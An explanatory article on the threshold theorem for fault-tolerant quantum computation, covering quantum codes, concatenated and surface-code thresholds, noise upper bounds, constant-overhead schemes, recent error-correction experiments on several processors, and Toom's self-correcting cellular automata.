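A quantum computer can run a computation of any length reliably if the error rate of its components is below a fixed positive threshold. Three groups proved versions of this theorem in 1996 and 1997: Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or; Alexei Kitaev; and Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek. The first proven thresholds were around one in a million. Later proofs reach about 0.1%, and simulations of a leading design, the surface code, give 0.5% to 1.1%.

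### Why quantum error correction seemed impossible

According to *An Introduction to Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, classical computers can do without error correction partly because they use so many electrons that one going wrong does little harm. A qubit, by contrast, may be a single particle. In *Resilient Quantum Computation*, Knill, Laflamme and Zurek give three reasons why majority voting doesn't carry over to qubits. First, no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Second, a vote seems to require reading the copies, which would destroy their superposition. Third, a qubit can drift by any amount, whereas a bit can only flip.

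Quantum codes overcome all three problems. The simplest example uses three qubits and corrects only bit flips. It encodes the superposition a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are unknown, as a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. The information lies in the entanglement between the three qubits. No single qubit carries a and b, so these are not three copies of the original.

If the second qubit flips, the state becomes a|010⟩ + b|101⟩. The computer measures whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree. Both answers are "no" for |010⟩ and for |101⟩, so they show that the second qubit flipped but reveal nothing about a and b. Flipping that qubit back restores the encoded state.

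Now suppose the second qubit only drifts, so that the state is 0.995 times the correct state plus 0.1 times the flipped one. The probability of each measurement result is the square of its coefficient. With probability 99%, the checks show no error, and the measurement itself returns the qubits to the correct state. With probability 1%, the checks show a flip, and the state becomes fully flipped, which the computer can correct. Measuring the checks thus turns a continuous error into a discrete one.

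Any error on one qubit is a combination of four cases: no error, a bit flip, a phase flip, or both flips. A code that corrects the last three therefore corrects every error on a single qubit. The three-qubit code cannot correct phase flips, but Steane's seven-qubit code corrects all three.

### Codes inside codes

Shor's methods for safely measuring checks made it possible to compute with faulty parts, but a computation of n operations still needed an error rate that fell in proportion to a power of 1/log n. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate* calls this requirement physically unreasonable. The threshold theorem removes it by nesting codes inside one another.

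One level of coding turns a component error rate of ε into a failure rate of at most Aε², where A is roughly the number of harmful pairs of locations in a module. To add a second level, the designer replaces every component of the module with a complete module of the same kind. These fail with probability Aε², so the larger module fails with probability at most A(Aε²)², or A³ε⁴. After k levels, the bound is

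A^(2^k − 1) × ε^(2^k) = ε₀(ε/ε₀)^(2^k), where ε₀ = 1/A.

If ε is below ε₀, each new level squares the ratio ε/ε₀, so the failure rate falls extremely fast. If ε is above ε₀, the bound grows and no longer guarantees reliability, although the design might still work. The value 1/A is therefore a lower bound on the true threshold.

In the formal proof, neighbouring modules overlap because the correction step after one gate is also the correction step before the next. Three faults, one of them in the shared step, can make both modules fail, so their failures aren't independent. Aliferis and colleagues count such a pair as a single failure of the later module, provided the earlier one would have worked without the shared step.

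The other complication is that a failed module doesn't behave exactly like a faulty component. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* warns that errors in the encoded computation need not follow the original noise model. What a failed module does to its encoded qubit can depend on errors already present in the block, so failures in different places can be correlated. The proof by Aliferis and his co-authors still holds because it depends only on where faults occur and allows them to have any effect.

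### How many levels a computation needs

For the seven-qubit code, A is about 36,500 after a small adjustment for helper blocks that fail their tests, so ε₀ is 2.7 × 10^-5. Suppose the components' error rate is a tenth of this, and the target is a failure rate of 10^-15 per encoded gate. One level of encoding gives a failure rate of 2.7 × 10^-7, two give 2.7 × 10^-9, three give 2.7 × 10^-13 and four give 2.7 × 10^-21, so meeting the target takes four levels. Each level replaces every qubit with seven, so one encoded qubit takes 7^4, or 2,401, physical qubits.

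The number depends strongly on how far the components are below the threshold.

| Component error rate divided by ε₀ | Levels needed for 10^-15 | Physical qubits per encoded qubit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 49 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 343 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 2,401 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 117,649 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 5,764,801 |

These figures leave out the helper qubits, and the number of operations grows even faster. One level turns a CNOT into 291 locations, so four levels can turn it into up to 291^4, or about 7 billion.

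For long computations, however, the overhead grows slowly. If the original circuit has L locations and may fail with probability at most δ, then Lε₀(ε/ε₀)^(2^k) must be no larger than δ, which gives

2^k ≥ log(ε₀L/δ) / log(ε₀/ε).

A block has 7^k qubits, or (2^k)^2.81, so the number of qubits per encoded qubit grows as log L to the power 2.81. The number of operations per CNOT grows at most as log L to the power 8.2. Overhead that grows as a fixed power of a logarithm is called polylogarithmic. In the example, the fourth level makes a gate 100 million times more reliable and uses seven times as many data qubits.

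The constant factors can still be large. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Overhead* puts them at hundreds or thousands for the most efficient designs available in 2013, and at billions for designs meant to achieve the highest possible threshold.

### What the theorem assumes

The computer needs a steady supply of fresh qubits, and it has to correct many blocks in parallel. Knill and colleagues estimate that if q qubits are in use and each can safely wait t time steps, the computer must carry out well over q/t operations per step.

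Threshold calculations usually assume that an ordinary computer interprets the checks instantly and without error. The theorem doesn't require this, since Aharonov and Ben-Or proved it for a machine that uses only noisy quantum operations until the final readout. But if the gates that decode the final answer are noisy too, the answer's error probability can't fall below about ε.

Slow processing is harmful because the data accumulate errors during the wait. *Composable Quantum Fault-Tolerance* (2025) avoids this problem in one of its constructions by assuming that the decoder, the program that works out which errors the checks indicate, runs instantaneously. Han and Liu (2026), in *Purely-logarithmic-time- and constant-space-overhead fault-tolerant quantum computation*, instead count the decoder's running time as waiting time for the qubits, with error correction continuing throughout.

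The noise must also be local. Han and Liu use a common condition called locally stochastic noise, which requires that for any set of s locations, the probability of faults at all of them is at most ε^s. Within this limit, faults can be correlated and can have any effect at the locations where they occur. The mathematician Gil Kalai, a prominent sceptic, argues that noise in real quantum computers would be more strongly correlated than this.

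Systematic errors require much better components. If every gate rotates its qubit slightly too far, the amplitudes of the errors can add up, and the probability of an error is the square of its amplitude. Knill and colleagues prove that a threshold also exists for many errors of this kind. It has about the same value, but it applies to the amplitude instead of the probability. An amplitude of one in a million corresponds to an error probability of one in a trillion.

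A qubit can also leave its two working states, for example when an ion moves to a third energy level. The usual correction steps can then fail, so the design needs extra gates that return such qubits to a working state.

### Proven and simulated thresholds

In *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*, Aharonov and Ben-Or estimated a threshold of about 10^-6. In 2006, Aliferis and his co-authors raised the proven value to 2.73 × 10^-5. They counted only the harmful pairs of locations in their module; counting every pair would have given 6 × 10^-6.

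The surface code has a much higher threshold and requires gates only between neighbouring qubits on a flat grid. Each check covers up to four adjacent qubits. A chain of errors triggers only the checks at its two ends, and the decoder has to infer which chain connects them. The actual errors and the decoder's correction damage the encoded qubit if together they form a chain that crosses the grid. Forming such a chain takes more errors on a larger grid.

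This code has no levels, so the nesting proof doesn't apply to it. In *Proof of finite surface code threshold for matching*, Fowler (2012) counted paths instead. He drew a network in space and time, with a point wherever a check could reveal an error and a line between any two points that a single fault could trigger. The decoder chooses the smallest set of errors that explains the check results, so it can fail only if some path across the network has errors on at least half of its lines.

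Each point has at most 12 neighbours, so a path that doesn't turn straight back has at most 11 choices at each step. The number of paths with m lines grows no faster than 11^m. If each line has an error with probability q, the chance that at least half of the lines on a given path have errors is at most about 2^m × q^(m/2). Multiplying these bounds gives (22√q)^m, which shrinks as the grid grows if q is below 1/484. In Fowler's model q is at most 2.8ε, so any component error rate below 0.074% is low enough. Earlier proofs for the surface code required error rates below about one in a billion.

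Stephens (2013), in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code*, estimated the threshold by simulation. For each error rate, he ran about a million trials with random faults, applied the decoder and recorded how often the encoded qubit was damaged. The threshold is the error rate at which larger grids stop performing better than smaller ones.

| Source and method | Code and assumptions | Threshold |
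|---|---|---|
| Knill and colleagues, proof | Seven-qubit code, with errors in waiting qubits | 0.00009% |
| Aliferis and colleagues, proof | Seven-qubit code, gates between distant qubits allowed | 0.0027% |
| Fowler, proof | Surface code, noise in every operation | 0.074% |
| Stephens, simulation | Surface code, noise in every operation | 0.50% to 0.91% |
| Stephens, simulation | Surface code, only two-qubit gates noisy | 1.14% |
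| Stephens, simulation | Surface code, checks misread but don't spread errors | 2.9% |
| Stephens, simulation | Surface code, perfect checks | 10.3% |

The proofs give lower values mainly because they make pessimistic assumptions wherever an exact calculation is too hard. Fowler's count includes paths that cross themselves, and it adds the probabilities of overlapping events as if they never happened together. Aliferis and his co-authors assume that every fault has the worst possible effect. When they made faults random instead, their estimate rose to 0.0094%, but this figure is not a rigorous bound. Simulations avoid these pessimistic assumptions, but they cover only small codes and particular kinds of noise. It took 17 errors in a row to cross Stephens's largest grid, and extending the result to larger grids means extrapolating from a pattern in the data.

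Simulated thresholds also depend on engineering details. Stephens simulated noise in every operation and found a threshold of 0.50% when measuring the checks took eight time steps and 0.85% when it took five. With six steps, the threshold was 0.67%, but it fell to 0.50% when the decoder ignored correlations between errors. *Resource optimization for fault-tolerant quantum computing* (2014) notes that proofs based on statistical physics can reach thresholds of 1% to 10%, but only by assuming that measuring the checks creates no correlated errors.

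Researchers are still extending the rigorous results to other codes. *Mixed-state topological order and error-correction thresholds in non-Abelian codes* (2026) proves that a three-dimensional surface code has thresholds of at least 0.061% for bit flips and 0.041% for phase flips. The proof uses what the paper describes as a loose bound on the number of possible error surfaces.

### Noise that no design can survive

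Upper bounds on the threshold usually concern depolarizing noise, which replaces a qubit with a completely random one with probability p. Alexander Razborov proved in *An Upper Bound on the Threshold Quantum Decoherence Rate* that if p is above 50%, a circuit of two-qubit gates loses all useful information about its input after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of its size. For gates on k qubits, the limit is 1 − 1/k.

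Kempe, Regev and colleagues (2008), in *Upper Bounds on the Noise Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Computing*, lowered the limit for two-qubit gates to 35.7%, even if one-qubit gates are almost perfect. They compare two runs of a circuit that start from different inputs. Noise shrinks the difference between the runs, while gates can concentrate what remains of it in fewer qubits. Above the limit, noise shrinks the difference faster than gates can concentrate it, so measuring the output qubit can't reveal which input was used.

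If CNOT is the only two-qubit gate, the limit falls to 29.3%. Replacing a bit with a random one flips it only half the time, so this limit matches the upper bound of a 14.6% bit-flip rate for classical circuits of two-input gates.

*New Limits on Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, by Buhrman, Cleve and colleagues, assumes that the gates the seven-qubit code performs transversally are perfect and that only the additional one-qubit gates, such as the T gate, are noisy. At about 45% noise, the additional gates no longer help, and an ordinary computer can simulate the whole circuit efficiently. *Noise Limits on Fault-Tolerant Fermionic Quantum Computing* (2026) derives a similar limit for computers that use fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons.

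These bounds are far above the rates at which known designs work, and nobody knows where between them the true threshold lies. Kempe and colleagues point out that a depolarizing channel can't transmit any quantum information when p is above one third. This suggests a similar limit for computation, but nobody has proved one. *A Converse for Fault-tolerant Quantum Computation* (2022) proves a weaker statement, that above a certain noise level no scheme can have constant or even polylogarithmic overhead in qubits.

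### Constant overhead

Nested codes need more physical qubits per encoded qubit as the computation grows, because each encoded qubit has its own block, which must get larger. In 2013, Daniel Gottesman proved that this number can stay constant if many encoded qubits share a large block. A longer computation still needs larger blocks, but each also holds more encoded qubits.

The method uses low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, in which each check covers only a few qubits and each qubit belongs to only a few checks, however large the block is. A small circuit can therefore measure each check, and a fault in it can damage only a few qubits. The code must also keep a constant rate R, the number of encoded qubits per physical qubit. *Quantum Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (2021) states that k encoded qubits need at most ηk/R physical qubits, where η is a constant above 1 that affects the threshold.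 If R is 1/10 and η is 2, each encoded qubit needs at most 20 physical qubits, regardless of how long the computation is.

Gottesman's theorem also required a fast decoder that works even when the checks are faulty. Fawzi, Grospellier and Leverrier met this condition in *Constant overhead quantum fault-tolerance with quantum expander codes* (2018). Gates on encoded data need helper states about as large as the block itself. To limit the number of helper qubits, the computer can work on a few encoded qubits at a time, but this slows the computation. In these first schemes, the slowdown grew as a power of the computation's size.

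Later schemes kept the number of physical qubits per encoded qubit constant and reduced the slowdown. In *Time-Efficient Constant-Space-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (2022), Yamasaki and Koashi brought the slowdown close to polylogarithmic by nesting codes that hold many qubits per block. In *Polylog-time- and constant-space-overhead fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2024), Tamiya, Koashi and Yamasaki made it polylogarithmic. Nguyen and Pattison came very close to a logarithmic slowdown in *Quantum fault tolerance with constant-space and logarithmic-time overheads* (2024), and Han and Liu achieved one in September 2026.

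Han and Liu use LDPC codes that can apply many encoded three-qubit gates in a single transversal step. The computer moves a batch of encoded qubits from storage to positions where these gates can act on them, applies the gates, moves the qubits back and reuses the helper qubits for the next batch. For a circuit of W qubits and depth D with an allowed error of δ, each layer takes time proportional to log(WD/δ). The qubit overhead is constant only if the circuit is wide enough to justify the shared workspace. The proof also allows gates between any two qubits, whereas the surface code needs gates only between neighbouring qubits.

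Most of these proofs assume that faults occur at random. *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with constant overhead for general noise* (2025) extends Gottesman's approach to general circuit noise.

A constant number of qubits doesn't mean a constant total cost, which also depends on how long the computer uses them. Bharti, Haug and Tanggara (2026), in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation cannot be achieved with constant spacetime overhead*, consider the simplest task, storing K qubits for S time steps with a total error of at most δ. They count one unit of cost for each physical qubit in each time step, and prove that the minimum cost is proportional to

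S × (K + log(S/δ)).

The logarithm arises for the same reason as in Gács and Gál's lower bound for classical circuits, since a single step of noise can erase every qubit that holds the data. If each qubit has a 1% chance of erasure per step, then storing even one qubit for a billion steps with an allowed error of 0.1% takes at least six physical qubits on average. The bound holds even if the computer knows which qubits the noise erased and can repair the rest perfectly.

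Many encoded qubits can share this extra overhead. In the same example, log(S/δ) is 27.6, far more than K for one encoded qubit but less than 3% of K for 1,024. Wide computations, such as standard versions of Shor's factoring algorithm, could therefore have a constant total overhead, but a few qubits that must last a very long time could not. A constant total overhead would require codes that allow a whole layer of encoded gates to be performed in a fixed number of steps. Existing general-purpose schemes with a constant overhead in qubits still need more time per layer as the computation grows.

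## Error suppression measured on quantum processors

Experiments have confirmed the threshold theorem's central prediction for stored qubits, that an encoded qubit becomes more reliable as its code grows. Google Quantum AI first demonstrated this clearly in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), where each increase in code size cut the error rate by slightly more than half. In October 2026, Quantinuum reported a twelvefold reduction per increase. Gates on encoded qubits are at an earlier stage, and most tests have used a single small code.

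### Code distance and the suppression factor

A surface code of distance d stores one encoded qubit in a square grid of d × d data qubits. Another d² − 1 qubits sit between them and carry out the checks, half for bit flips and half for phase flips. The shortest chain of errors across the grid has d errors. The decoder chooses the fewest errors consistent with the checks, so (d + 1)/2 errors along one of these paths can cause it to complete the chain. A distance-3 code therefore corrects any single error, a distance-5 code any two and a distance-7 code any three.

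Each time d rises by 2, one more fault has to occur before the encoded qubit fails. If ε is the component error rate and ε_t the threshold, the logical error rate per cycle of checks follows approximately

E(d) ∝ (ε/ε_t)^((d+1)/2).

Going from distance d to d + 2 divides the logical error rate by the suppression factor,

Λ = E(d)/E(d + 2) ≈ ε_t/ε.

Physicists describe an experiment as below threshold if Λ is greater than 1. According to *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), encoding defeats its own purpose if Λ is less than 1.

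Google measured a logical error rate of 0.143% at distance 7 and a Λ of 2.14. If Λ stays the same, distance 9 should give 0.143%/2.14, or 0.067%, and distance 11 should give 0.031%. The table continues this calculation and adds a case where components fail half as often, which doubles Λ.

| Distance | Physical qubits (2d² − 1) | Error per cycle, Λ = 2.14 | Error per cycle, Λ = 4.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
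| 7 | 97 | 1.4 × 10^-3 | 8.9 × 10^-5 |
| 11 | 241 | 3.1 × 10^-4 | 4.9 × 10^-6 |
| 15 | 449 | 6.8 × 10^-5 | 2.7 × 10^-7 |
| 21 | 881 | 7.0 × 10^-6 | 3.4 × 10^-9 |
| 27 | 1,457 | 7.1 × 10^-7 | 4.3 × 10^-11 |

Being only just below the threshold is of little practical use. If Λ were 1.1 and the starting point were the same, reaching an error rate of one in a million would take distance 161 and about 52,000 physical qubits, compared with 1,457 in the table.

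### Google's surface-code memory

Google's processor has 105 superconducting qubits. The distance-7 code used 101 of them, including four that helped remove leakage, which occurs when a qubit leaves its two working states. The team prepared a known encoded state, ran up to 250 cycles of checks, read out the data qubits and tested whether the decoder recovered the original state. They ran the distance-3 code in nine places on the same chip and the distance-5 code in four, then averaged the results so that a good or bad region would not distort the comparison.

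The encoded qubit at distance 7 lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best of its physical qubits and 3.4 times as long as the median one.

The team also looked for the threshold directly by adding errors on purpose. They rotated the qubits by small angles and recorded how often the checks signalled an error. The logical error rates for the three code distances crossed when the checks signalled errors about 20% of the time. Without added errors, the checks signalled errors about 8% of the time, well below the crossing point and in the range where larger codes do better.

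Below the crossing, however, the logical error rate depended less strongly on component errors than the formula predicts. The measured exponents were about 80% of (d + 1)/2, and the team suspected that correlated errors were the cause. If the same shortfall held at distance 27, halving the component error rate would make the encoded qubit about 2,400 times more reliable, not 16,000 times. The last column of the table may therefore be too optimistic.

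A computer also has to interpret the checks as fast as they arrive, because some encoded gates depend on earlier measurement results and a growing backlog would stall the computation. This is difficult with superconducting qubits because one cycle takes only 1.1 microseconds. On a separate 72-qubit chip, Google decoded a distance-5 code in real time for up to a million cycles. The decoder finished an average of 63 microseconds after the last measurement, however long the run. The logical error rate was 0.35% per cycle, compared with 0.27% when a slower, more accurate decoder processed the same data afterwards. The experiment did not feed the decoder's results back into a computation.

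### Rare bursts of errors

An error rate of 0.1% is too high to reveal problems that occur once in a billion cycles. To look for them, Google used a repetition code, a line of qubits that protects against only one kind of error, either bit flips or phase flips. This code needs only 57 qubits to reach distance 29, and its logical error rate falls much faster with distance.

Up to distance 15, the results closely matched the theory. Λ was 8.4 between distances 5 and 11. At distance 15, halving the rate at which the checks detected errors made logical errors 250 times rarer, close to the predicted factor of 2^8, or 256. Beyond distance 15, the improvement slowed, and the logical error rate levelled off at about 10^-10 per cycle. If Λ had stayed at 8.4, the rate would have fallen by another factor of three million between distances 15 and 29.

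Bursts of correlated errors caused this floor. The processor had six large bursts in 5.5 hours of operation, or 2 × 10^10 cycles. Each burst affected about 30 neighbouring qubits and faded over roughly 400 microseconds. Google did not know what caused them. An earlier chip had a floor of about 10^-6 because high-energy impacts disturbed it about every ten seconds. The team credits a change in the design of the qubits' junctions with removing that problem.

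At 1.1 microseconds per cycle, a floor of 10^-10 means an encoded qubit fails about once every three hours. In a machine with a thousand such qubits, one would fail about every 11 seconds. Adding qubits to the code would not help much, because a burst can damage many of them at once.

Atom Computing and collaborators (2026) point out in *Quantum error correction with the toric code* that a threshold is strictly a property of an infinite family of codes, whereas an experiment compares only a few sizes. In the repetition-code test, for example, measurements up to distance 11 would not have shown the floor.

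### Stored qubits in 2026

Quantinuum builds processors from trapped ions, which it can move so that any two can interact. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) stored encoded qubits on Quantinuum's Helios processor. The colour code resembles the surface code but has checks on four or six qubits, and it allows more transversal gates.

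Each run had 20 cycles of checks. The distance-3 code failed in 178 of 15,840 runs, the distance-5 code in 17 of 21,600 and the distance-7 code in 3 of 29,000. The distance-7 result corresponds to an error rate of 0.0005% per cycle, which *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reported as a record low. A fit to all three distances gives a Λ of 12, with an uncertainty of about 2 or 3. The failure rate fell about 14-fold from distance 3 to distance 5 and about 8-fold from distance 5 to distance 7, but three failures are too few to show whether the improvement is slowing.

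If Λ stays near 12, a distance-9 colour code with 121 qubits would have an error rate below one in a million. Google's surface code would need 1,457 qubits to reach that rate. But the distance-7 test covered only 580,000 cycles, so it would almost certainly have missed an event as rare as Google's bursts.

Much of the gain came from dealing with leakage. An ion in Helios can leak from its working states into six other energy levels, and its later gates spread errors to other ions. The error-correction circuit already reduced leakage errors by regularly replacing data ions with fresh ones. Using lasers to return leaked ions to their working states reduced the logical error rate a further fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

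Neutral-atom machines hold atoms in focused laser beams, and some of the atoms escape during a computation. Atom Computing's machine replaces them from a reservoir, which it refills while the computation runs. The machine used this method while running a toric code, a surface code whose opposite edges join. After four cycles, the larger of two codes had a lower logical error rate, with an average Λ of 1.30. In longer runs, the larger code ran for up to 70 cycles, with error rates per cycle of 0.64% for one type of error and 3.0% for the other. The smaller code ran for up to 90 cycles, with rates of 0.63% and 3.4%, too close to the larger code's to show a clear gain. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026) describes the company's announcement as proof that errors decrease with more qubits, but the measurements support this only for short runs.

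| Processor | Code and distances | Λ | Logical error rate per cycle, largest code | Cycles per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, superconducting, 2024 | Surface code; 3, 5 and 7 | 2.14 | 0.143% | Up to 250 |
| Quantinuum, trapped ions, 2026 | Colour code; 3, 5 and 7 | 12 | 0.0005% | 20 |
| Atom Computing, neutral atoms, 2026 | Toric code; 3 or 4 and 4 or 6, depending on the type of error | 1.30 after 4 cycles | 0.64% and 3.0% in long runs | Up to 90 |

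Error suppression has also appeared on an IBM processor that outside users can access over the internet. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that logical errors per cycle fell as the code distance increased, in regions of the chip selected for the test.

### Gates on encoded qubits

Lavasani and his co-authors also tested gates, using random sequences of up to 209 Clifford gates on two encoded qubits. Clifford gates include CNOT but not the T gate. The error rate per gate was 0.095% without encoding, 0.07% at distance 3 and 0.007% at distance 5. The improvement from distance 3 to distance 5 was ninefold, with a margin of error from about fivefold to 17-fold, so error suppression now extends to some gates as well as storage. The same test at distance 7 needed more qubits than Helios has.

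Gates are harder on a flat superconducting chip, where only neighbouring qubits interact. The usual method is lattice surgery, which temporarily joins two patches of surface code by measuring new checks along their shared border. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor*, used it with related methods to perform a full set of Clifford gates on a 107-qubit chip. The average fidelity, a measure of how closely a gate matches the ideal one, was 85.4% for the one-qubit Hadamard gate and 64.3% for a CNOT, which took six cycles of checks. Both figures include errors in preparing and reading the test states. A CNOT with completely random output would score 25%.

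Lin and colleagues kept every run, but they tested only distance 3, so their results can't show whether larger patches would work better. *Teleportation of Logical Qubits using Lattice Surgery with Superconducting Circuits* (2026) describes transferring a state from one encoded qubit to another, also at distance 3.

The helper states that make T gates possible are called magic states. Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026) announced in *Bringing the magic* that Google had made them on its own hardware by cultivation, which tests a state in a small code before moving it to a larger one. Kitson (2026) reports in *Google improves reliability of quantum computers with more efficient technique* that this reduced errors about 40-fold. According to AiSeek's *Google Reduces Quantum Computing Error Rate by 40-Fold with New Method* (2026), only about 8% of attempts passed the tests, so each usable state took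 about 12 attempts. This waste is tolerable because magic states, like other helper states, contain no data from the computation.

### Discarded runs and complete algorithms

Post-selection, which discards an entire computation whenever a check signals an error, can make the remaining results very accurate. However, the share of runs that survive shrinks exponentially with the length of the computation, just as the success rate of an unprotected computation does. Error correction avoids this by letting a run continue after an error.

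Some of the experiments with the most encoded qubits used codes that can only detect errors. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes an experiment with 30 encoded qubits in 80 atoms and a distance-2 code, which can detect a single error but can't locate it. An earlier neutral-atom machine ran algorithms on 48 encoded qubits and performed up to ten times better than with bare qubits. According to *A Three-Layer Architecture for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* (2026), it stored three encoded qubits in every eight atoms, also at distance 2.

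IBM (2026) announced a computation with the University of Chicago that used 70 encoded qubits, 2,415 encoded two-qubit operations and 468 T gates. IBM reported an effective logical error rate one tenth of the physical rate. It calls this error correction, but its description refers to detecting errors and doesn't give the share of runs kept. The result shows that encoding can improve a large computation, but not that the improvement would grow with code size.

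Perlin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Execution of Error-Corrected Quantum Algorithms*, ran one algorithm for optimization and another for solving equations on Quantinuum's processors, with every encoded qubit in Steane's seven-qubit code. The largest run used 12 encoded qubits and 2,132 physical two-qubit gates, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). The encoded data took up 84 of the 97 physical qubits, leaving 13 for everything else. The team used fault-tolerant components but did not establish that the computation as a whole was fault-tolerant.

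Preskill (2026), in *Quantum error correction gets real*, estimates that current machines can perform thousands of two-qubit operations, while a wide range of applications would need billions or trillions. As a next step, Lavasani and his co-authors propose running a circuit with both Clifford and T gates, decoded in real time, to test whether its errors also decrease as the code grows. They have not yet prepared magic states in the colour code accurately enough to show that improvement, and they decoded all their experiments after the runs. However, one of their decoders could keep pace with the processor's checks when they replayed the recorded data on a laptop.

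## Cellular automata and distributed systems that repair themselves

In most of the quantum experiments, an ordinary computer collected the results of the checks from the whole processor and worked out the corrections. Some systems correct their own errors without a central controller, even though every part is unreliable and follows the same rule. In two dimensions, a simple vote among neighbouring cells can preserve a bit indefinitely. Peter Gács and John Reif used this vote to design a reliable three-dimensional computer. Gács also showed that even a single line of cells can compute reliably, although his design is extremely complicated. Self-stabilizing systems, which computer scientists developed for networks, can recover from any amount of damage, but only if faults stop for long enough.

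### Grids of identical cells

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a finite number of states. At every time step, all the cells simultaneously apply the same rule, which sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of a few neighbours. In a noisy automaton, each cell breaks the rule with probability at most ε at each step. As with noisy gates, these faults are temporary.

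Cellular automata are appealing partly because they need only short physical connections. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, points out that von Neumann had to assume that faults never affect his intricate wiring. That wiring also can't fit into three-dimensional space unless some wires get longer as the machine grows, and longer wires fail more often. With a cellular automaton, the only such assumption is that faults never change the rule.

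The simplest task for such a grid is to store one bit. The cells start either all at 0 or all at 1, and the grid succeeds if, at every later time, each cell still has its starting value with a probability of at least, say, two thirds. No finite grid can do this forever, because faults will eventually hit all its cells at once, so mathematicians ask whether an infinite grid can. If it can, the time for which a finite grid stores the bit can grow exponentially with the grid's size; otherwise, enlarging the grid stops helping beyond a certain size.

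### Why ordinary majority voting fails

In a line of cells that should all be 0, each cell adopts the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. A single wrong cell returns to 0 in one step. Two adjacent wrong cells survive, because each forms a majority with the other. Faults then move the two ends of this island of wrong cells back and forth at random. According to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, the island will eventually vanish, but the expected time is infinite, and many other islands appear in the meantime.

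On a two-dimensional grid, the natural rule is for each cell to take the majority value among itself and its four nearest neighbours. Without faults, this rule preserves a square island of cells that differ from their surroundings, because even a corner cell shares its value with two neighbours, giving it three of the five votes. When faults affect both values equally often, they wear the corners away, and an island n cells wide disappears in about n² steps.

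If faults produce 1s more often than 0s, large enough islands of 1s grow instead of shrinking. Suppose an extra row of 1s covers part of an island's edge. A fault can lengthen this row by one cell, and the new cell stays 1 because two of its neighbours are 1s. A fault can shorten the row in the same way, but this happens less often, so the edge advances at a constant speed. Wear at the corners shrinks the island at an average speed of only about 1/n, which is too slow to offset the advance when the island is large. Even for unbiased faults, nobody has proved whether this rule preserves a bit.

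### How Toom's rule removes errors

In the 1970s, the Russian mathematician Andrei Toom found rules that solve this problem. In the best-known rule, each cell adopts the majority value among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. The diagram shows what happens to a square of nine wrong cells if no new faults occur. Wrong cells appear as # and correct ones as dots, with north at the top.

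```
Start    Step 1   Step 2   Step 3   Step 4   Step 5
###      ##.      #..      ...      ...      ...
###      ###      ##.      #..      ...      ...
###      ###      ###      ##.      #..      ...
```

In the first step, the cell at the north-eastern corner changes because its northern and eastern neighbours are both correct and outvote it. The two cells next to it then also have correct northern and eastern neighbours, so they change in the second step. The island loses one diagonal per step until nothing is left. It can't grow to the west or south, because a correct cell just west of it has only one wrong input, its eastern neighbour, and a correct cell just south of it also has only one, its northern neighbour.

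A square island n cells wide disappears after 2n − 1 steps, so one 100 cells wide takes 199. An irregular island fits inside a right-angled triangle with its right angle at the south-west, and the triangle's longest side moves inwards by one cell per step, whatever the island's size. Rare faults slow the shrinking but can't stop it, even if they are all biased in the same direction.

### Toom's theorem

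Toom called a rule an eroder if, without faults, it removes every finite island of 1s from a grid of 0s. A two-state rule is monotone if changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Toom proved that a monotone two-state rule keeps a grid of 0s almost entirely correct under sufficiently rare faults if and only if it is an eroder. A memory must also remove islands of 0s from a grid of 1s. Toom's rule does both because it treats 0s and 1s alike.

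The faults need not be independent, since the theorem also covers locally stochastic noise, the condition that Han and Liu use for quantum computers.

Toom also found a geometric test for eroders. For each set of input cells that forces the output to be 0 when all of them are 0, the test takes the smallest convex shape containing the set. The rule is an eroder exactly when no point belongs to all of these shapes. Under Toom's rule, any two of the three inputs can force the output, so the smallest shapes are the three sides of a triangle, which have no common point. In a five-cell majority, any three cells can force the output, and every shape contains the central cell. That rule is therefore not an eroder, which is consistent with the square island that never shrinks.

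*Squeezing codes* (2025) describes automata that preserve a bit without majority votes, and proves this by showing that they meet Toom's conditions. *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (2022) notes that an eroder can lose its protection against noise if cells skip updates at random. However, the mathematician Lawrence Gray proved in 1999 that Toom's own rule still works when cells update at random times.

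Simulations suggest that Toom's rule preserves a bit at fault rates up to about 6%. Independent three-way votes can tolerate almost 16.7%, but neighbouring cells in a grid depend on many of the same earlier cells, so their errors are not independent. Piotr Berman and Janos Simon proved that the rule works at rates up to about 10^-7, and *Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours* (2022) raised the proven rate to 2.8 × 10^-6, about 20,000 times lower than the simulated value.

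### A reliable computer in three dimensions

In 1988, Gács and Reif showed how to build a computer using Toom's rule. Their construction takes any one-dimensional automaton, including one that simulates a general-purpose computer, and replaces each cell with a plane of copies. At every step, each plane applies Toom's rule, and then each line of cells perpendicular to the planes applies the original automaton's rule. Each line runs its own copy of the computation. Toom's rule keeps the copies in agreement, as von Neumann's restoring organ does, but uses only connections between neighbours.

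The computer runs as fast as the original automaton. If the original has S cells and runs for T steps, each cell needs a number of copies proportional to the square of log(ST), so squaring ST quadruples the number of copies per cell.

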